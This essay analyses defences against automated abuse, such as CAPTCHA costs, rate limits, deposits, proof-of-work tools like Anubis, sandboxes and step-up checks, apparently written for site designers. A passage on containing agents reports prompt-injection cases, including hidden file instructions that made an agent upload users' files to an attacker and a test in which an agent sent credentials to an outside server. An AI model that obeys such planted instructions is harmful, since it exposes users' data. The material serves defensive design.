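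Solving CAPTCHAs used to cost more. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues studied the market as both customers and workers in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010). In 2007, advertisements offered workers up to $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs. By 2010 the usual offer was $0.75, because the work needed no training and employers could hire wherever wages were lowest. Customers paid at least $1 per thousand, ten times the lowest price in 2026. Most services got 86% to 89% of answers right, and a typical answer took 14 seconds.

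In 2010, people were also cheaper than software. Suppose a program cost $10,000 to write and solved one kind of CAPTCHA 30% of the time. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that it would need more than 65 million attempts to become cheaper than workers at $0.50 per thousand solved, and the site would probably change its CAPTCHA long before then. A general AI model avoids the expense of writing a new program for each kind of puzzle, but it isn't always cheaper. The cheapest model in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* cost nearly 50 cents per solved puzzle, about 90 times the highest price in the 2026 list, though those puzzles were unusually hard.

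Motoyama and colleagues therefore treat a CAPTCHA as a small charge on each account. They use an estimate that one spam message earns $0.00001, but warn that it comes from a single study of a different way of sending spam. If solving a thousand CAPTCHAs costs $1, a spammer breaks even after sending about 100 messages from a new email account, and loses money if the service closes the account sooner. With the same revenue and 2026 prices, the spammer would break even after somewhere between 10 and 500 messages. An email service might limit new accounts to 100 messages without many complaints, but a limit of ten would annoy many honest newcomers. Cheaper solving therefore hurts newcomers even if they never see a CAPTCHA, because the service needs a lower limit to make spam unprofitable.

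### Limits on speed and volume

A rate limit caps how often something can happen in a given time, and how well it works depends on what it counts. In late 2024, crawlers (programs that copy websites in bulk) were overwhelming the library catalog of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. *Mitigating Aggressive Crawler Traffic in the Age of Generative AI* (Casden, Romani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the library first blocked any network address that sent 80 requests in five minutes, then lowered the limit to 60. Each change helped briefly, until new crawlers arrived at a slightly slower pace. In one week, 3.6 million requests came from 207,351 addresses, or about 17 per address, so a limit low enough to stop them would also stop a student looking for a few books.

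The library then tried limiting searches that put a heavy load on its servers. Its catalog lets people narrow a search with filters such as language and subject, and crawlers were requesting huge numbers of odd combinations. Searches for "Finnish" and "Music" rose from 15 in all of November to 11,329 on December 4. The library began banning addresses that used too many filters at once, with the limit set between 8 and 12. Requests fell by more than 81% the following week, even though they came from slightly more addresses. In five months, only one user reported a problem with the limit.

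Casden and colleagues call this rule bot detection, but it also protects the server from any person who makes such a search. After nearly a month, the crawlers got around it by using fewer filters and more addresses. The library still kept the rule because removing it brought the outages back.

Limits work better when they are tied to something that is hard to get in bulk. Duke University Libraries temporarily block any library account that downloads more than 500 MB in 30 minutes. A crawler can rent thousands of network addresses much more easily than it can get thousands of library accounts. A shop might set limits per payment card, and a ticket seller might set them per personhood credential. But a download limit also interrupts a researcher who needs a large set of scanned maps, so there should be a way to ask for more.

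### Deposits

A refundable deposit makes abuse expensive but gives honest people their money back. Suppose a forum takes $5 from each new member, returns it after 30 days, and keeps it if the account has sent spam. If the forum catches half of the spam accounts, the spammer loses an average of $2.50 per account, far more than the 2 cents each one earns. Opening 10,000 accounts would also tie up $50,000 for a month.

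The forum has to recognize spam, but it doesn't need to know who or what opened an account. If it closes a member's account by mistake, she loses her $5. Somebody without a bank card can't join, and $5 may be a lot for someone with very little money, even if she gets it back. A deposit large enough to deter the scalper would turn away many more people.

### Proof of work

Proof of work requires visitors to use computer time rather than pay money. The website sends a random string, and the visitor's browser must find a number that gives a result starting with several zeros when a standard function scrambles it with the string. The browser can find the number only by repeated guessing, but the site can check it with one calculation. Xu and Li describe two uses. One is to make each email or other request take a little computer time, which adds up for anyone sending in bulk. The other is to protect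 a server from floods of connections by setting aside no resources for a visitor until the server receives a correct answer.

*NGCaptcha* (2025) describes a check that combines proof of work with a picture test. The computation takes a typical browser one to two seconds, and the designers argue that the burden becomes considerable in a large attack. But at two seconds each, a million puzzles take about 556 hours of computing, which would cost only $28 at an assumed price of five cents an hour. That is less than the $100 that the cheapest solving service would charge for a million CAPTCHAs.

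Many websites have adopted proof of work anyway to keep out crawlers that collect data for AI companies. The best-known program is Anubis, which launched in January 2025 and soon had nearly 200,000 downloads, according to 404 Media's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*. When GNOME, which makes a free desktop for Linux computers, installed it, only 2,690 of 84,056 requests (3.2%) passed, according to Slashdot's *Open Source Devs Say AI Crawlers Dominate Traffic*. Most of the rest were probably automated, but they would also include requests from anyone who gave up waiting. Duke University Libraries began using Anubis in June 2025 and noticed that its websites became much faster. At the worst times, its catalog had received more than 40 requests a second, compared with about one from normal use.

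The extra computing time probably doesn't explain these successes. Duke says that bots usually can't run the small program that solves Anubis's puzzle. If so, Anubis worked because many crawlers didn't run the program, and it would stop working once they started. Brucker (2025), in *More attacks by dump AI-bots*, reported "quite some success" with Anubis but expected crawlers to start solving its puzzles once enough websites used them. Corbet, of the Linux news site LWN, expected the same and pointed out that the people who run crawlers don't use their own computers, so they have little reason to care about extra computing time. This seems to have happened at Codeberg, a code-hosting community in Berlin. Briefly's *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense* reports that Anubis worked there until crawlers learned to get past it and the site slowed down badly. An AI agent in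 an ordinary browser has even less trouble, because the browser runs the program automatically.

In *Anubis* (August 2025), Ormandy estimated what the puzzles would cost a large crawler. Solving one puzzle usually gave access to a site for a week, and about 11,500 sites might have been using Anubis. A small virtual machine of the kind Google offers for free could solve a puzzle for each site in about six minutes. By this estimate, computing would cost less than a cent a month until several million sites used Anubis.

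People with slow devices wait much longer. Slashdot relays reports of phone users waiting up to two minutes, and says delays can be significant when many people open the same link at once. Duke warns that people with older browsers, or who have turned off cookies or JavaScript (the language the puzzle is written in), are more likely to be blocked. Making the puzzle harder lengthens the wait on a cheap phone long before it matters to a company with a data center. Proof of work can still protect a server from a flood of careless requests, but it is a poor way to protect anything valuable.

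### Limiting what an agent can damage

A site or an agent's maker can also limit how much harm a successful attack does. This helps most when the agent is allowed to be there, as a coding agent is on its owner's computer.

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files a program can change and which servers it can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code, in which the agent can change files in its project folder and connect to approved servers without asking each time. The sandbox needs the network limit to stop a hijacked agent from sending out any secret file it can read, and the file limit to stop the agent from escaping the sandbox and then reaching the network.

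The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. At that rate, a developer who used to answer 50 prompts in a session would now answer 8. The figure measures interruptions, not harm, and nobody knows how many of the removed prompts she would have read properly. The sandbox's limits apply whether or not she is paying attention.

These controls also apply when the user herself gives the agent a harmful instruction. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a task that looked routine but included sending login credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. An automated reviewer would have had little reason to object, since the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only the limits on file and network access work in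 such a case.

A limit can still allow too much. Anthropic let another of its agents, Claude Cowork, contact Anthropic's servers because the agent couldn't work without them. Outside researchers showed that hidden instructions in a file could make it upload a user's files to an attacker's account on those servers. The sandbox worked as designed, but permission to contact a server included permission to do anything the server offered. Anthropic now blocks requests that don't belong to the user's session. A shopper who lets her agent use a shop might make the same mistake if the shop also sells gift cards, which are easy to pass on to a thief.

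Narrower permissions can help. Claude Cowork can let the agent read and change files in a folder but not delete them. The agent also gets its own temporary key, which can be canceled without affecting the user's login. A drawback of these limits is that companies' security software can't monitor the agent's sandbox for attacks.

For the T-shirt errand, the shopper could give her agent a payment card that works only at that shop and has a $30 limit. A hijacked agent could still waste the $30, but it couldn't empty her bank account. The limit matters because attackers can keep trying. In one test of hidden instructions, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time when attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt. The shopper should therefore expect that an attack may occasionally succeed, and set the limit at an amount she is willing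 to lose.

### Delays, undo and earned trust

Some harm is easier to reverse than to predict. If a shop lets customers cancel any order for an hour, a shopper can fix a wrong size whether she or her agent chose it. To limit the harm from a stolen account, the shop could notify the owner through her old contact details and wait 24 hours before using a new delivery address. Using a fast agent would not shorten the thief's wait.

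A delay protects only people who see the message in time, so it does little for a customer who reads her email once a week. It also hurts someone who needs a coat tomorrow. Some actions, such as sending a private photograph to a stranger, can't be undone, so they need narrower permissions from the start.

A site can also give new accounts low limits and raise them as each account builds a good record. But if the limits rise too quickly, patient thieves benefit. Suppose a shop lets customers pay after delivery, and a thief can resell goods for 70% of their price. He pays for three orders at the account's full limit, then disappears with the fourth (all numbers are invented).

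| How the limit grows | Limits on the four orders | Thief's profit if he steals the first order | Thief's profit if he steals the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles each time | $50, $100, $200, $400 | $35 | $175 |
| Rises by $10 each time | $50, $60, $70, $80 | $35 | $2 |

With slow growth, the thief gains nothing by waiting, but the shop still loses the first $50 if he steals at once. An agent could cheaply manage many such accounts for a long time, so the shop can't rely on thieves losing patience.

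This control disadvantages honest people with no record, such as a new arrival in the country or a woman who always used her husband's account before their divorce. It can also be bypassed with a stolen account, which comes with the trust its owner earned, much as a trusted browser helped any agent pass in *Broken Gates*. The shop should therefore lower the limits for a while after a password reset.

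### Extra checks and human help

A step-up check is an extra check that appears only when the stakes or the doubts are high enough. Motoyama and colleagues argue that it should appear when an account would start to make money for an attacker. Before that, a less demanding control is enough, and most legitimate users never see the stricter one. In 2010, Google asked for a code sent by text message only after a visitor had passed a CAPTCHA and crossed some threshold, such as several sign-ups from one address. Gmail accounts had typically sold for $8 per thousand on the black market, but afterwards they became hard to find at any price. This evidence is anecdotal, but it concerns the price and availability of accounts, which the check was supposed to change.

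The library in North Carolina did something similar with Turnstile. It put the check only in front of filtered searches, ran it at most once a day per visitor, and exempted people on the campus network. In the first four months, two users reported trouble with it, though others may have gone elsewhere without telling the library.

Every check will block some people, so a site needs another way for them to get access. Duke's blocking message links to a contact form, and library staff usually reply within five business days. That wait may be acceptable for a catalog search, but it is too long for concert tickets that go on sale today.

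As with audio CAPTCHAs, an alternative route can become the easiest one for attackers. When Motoyama and colleagues signed up with one of the CAPTCHA-solving services, it telephoned to verify the account and asked only whether they had opened it. The person who said yes had a voice that clearly didn't match the gender of the name on the account, but the service approved it anyway.

Accounts opened through staff should have the same low starting limits as all the others, so that an attacker who fools the help desk gets only one nearly worthless account for a ten-minute call. This is better than training staff to recognize agents by voice, which would again depend on telling people from agents. Agents could still flood the phone lines, so the shop should limit how many accounts each payment card or delivery address can request this way, and keep some appointments for people who have been waiting.

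### Opening an account at the T-shirt shop

Suppose the shop used to give new customers $10 off their first order. Somebody who had a 50% chance of success and could turn the whole discount into cash could spend up to $5 on each fake account before losing money on average, enough for 1,000 CAPTCHAs at the highest 2026 price. The shop now gives the discount on the third order. Honest customers have to wait for it, but opening an account without buying anything is no longer worthwhile.

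Its new sign-up process has no puzzle. The customer enters an email address and clicks a link in the message she receives, which is easier than copying a code. Her agent can help without having to pass for a person.

| Step | Harm it limits | Who might be refused or delayed | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 20 sign-ups an hour from one network address, further visitors join a queue | Floods of new accounts | Students on a shared campus network | Waiting time, and how many people leave the queue |
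| New accounts can order up to $100 of goods and no gift cards until the first payment clears | Fraud with stolen cards | Someone buying shirts for a whole team | Loss per abusive account, and how many honest customers reach the limit |
| Anyone who wants more can confirm a phone number, pay a small deposit or show a personhood credential | Larger fraud by patient attackers | Someone with no phone, spare money or credential | Completion rate for each option, including among people who use assistive technology |
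| Staff can help by phone, text chat or letter | Honest people being locked out | Someone who can't wait for a reply | Waiting time, and later abuse by accounts opened this way |
| A new delivery address takes effect after 24 hours | Theft from existing accounts | Someone who has just moved | How many changes the owners cancel, and how many honest orders arrive late |

The numbers in the table are only starting points. A shop that sells $900 jackets would need a different order limit, and one with many customers on shared networks would need a longer allowance before the queue starts. The three options in the third row differ in how difficult or expensive they are for an attacker to use, so the shop should raise the limit less for the weaker ones.

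The low starting limits also make it affordable to measure the extra check's mistakes. The shop could randomly pick 100 of the sign-ups it would normally send to the check and let them through without it. Under the $100 limit, the shop would risk at most $10,000 worth of goods and would probably lose much less. After a few months, it could count how many sign-ups paid normally and how many led to fraud, though the count would miss fraud that nobody reports.
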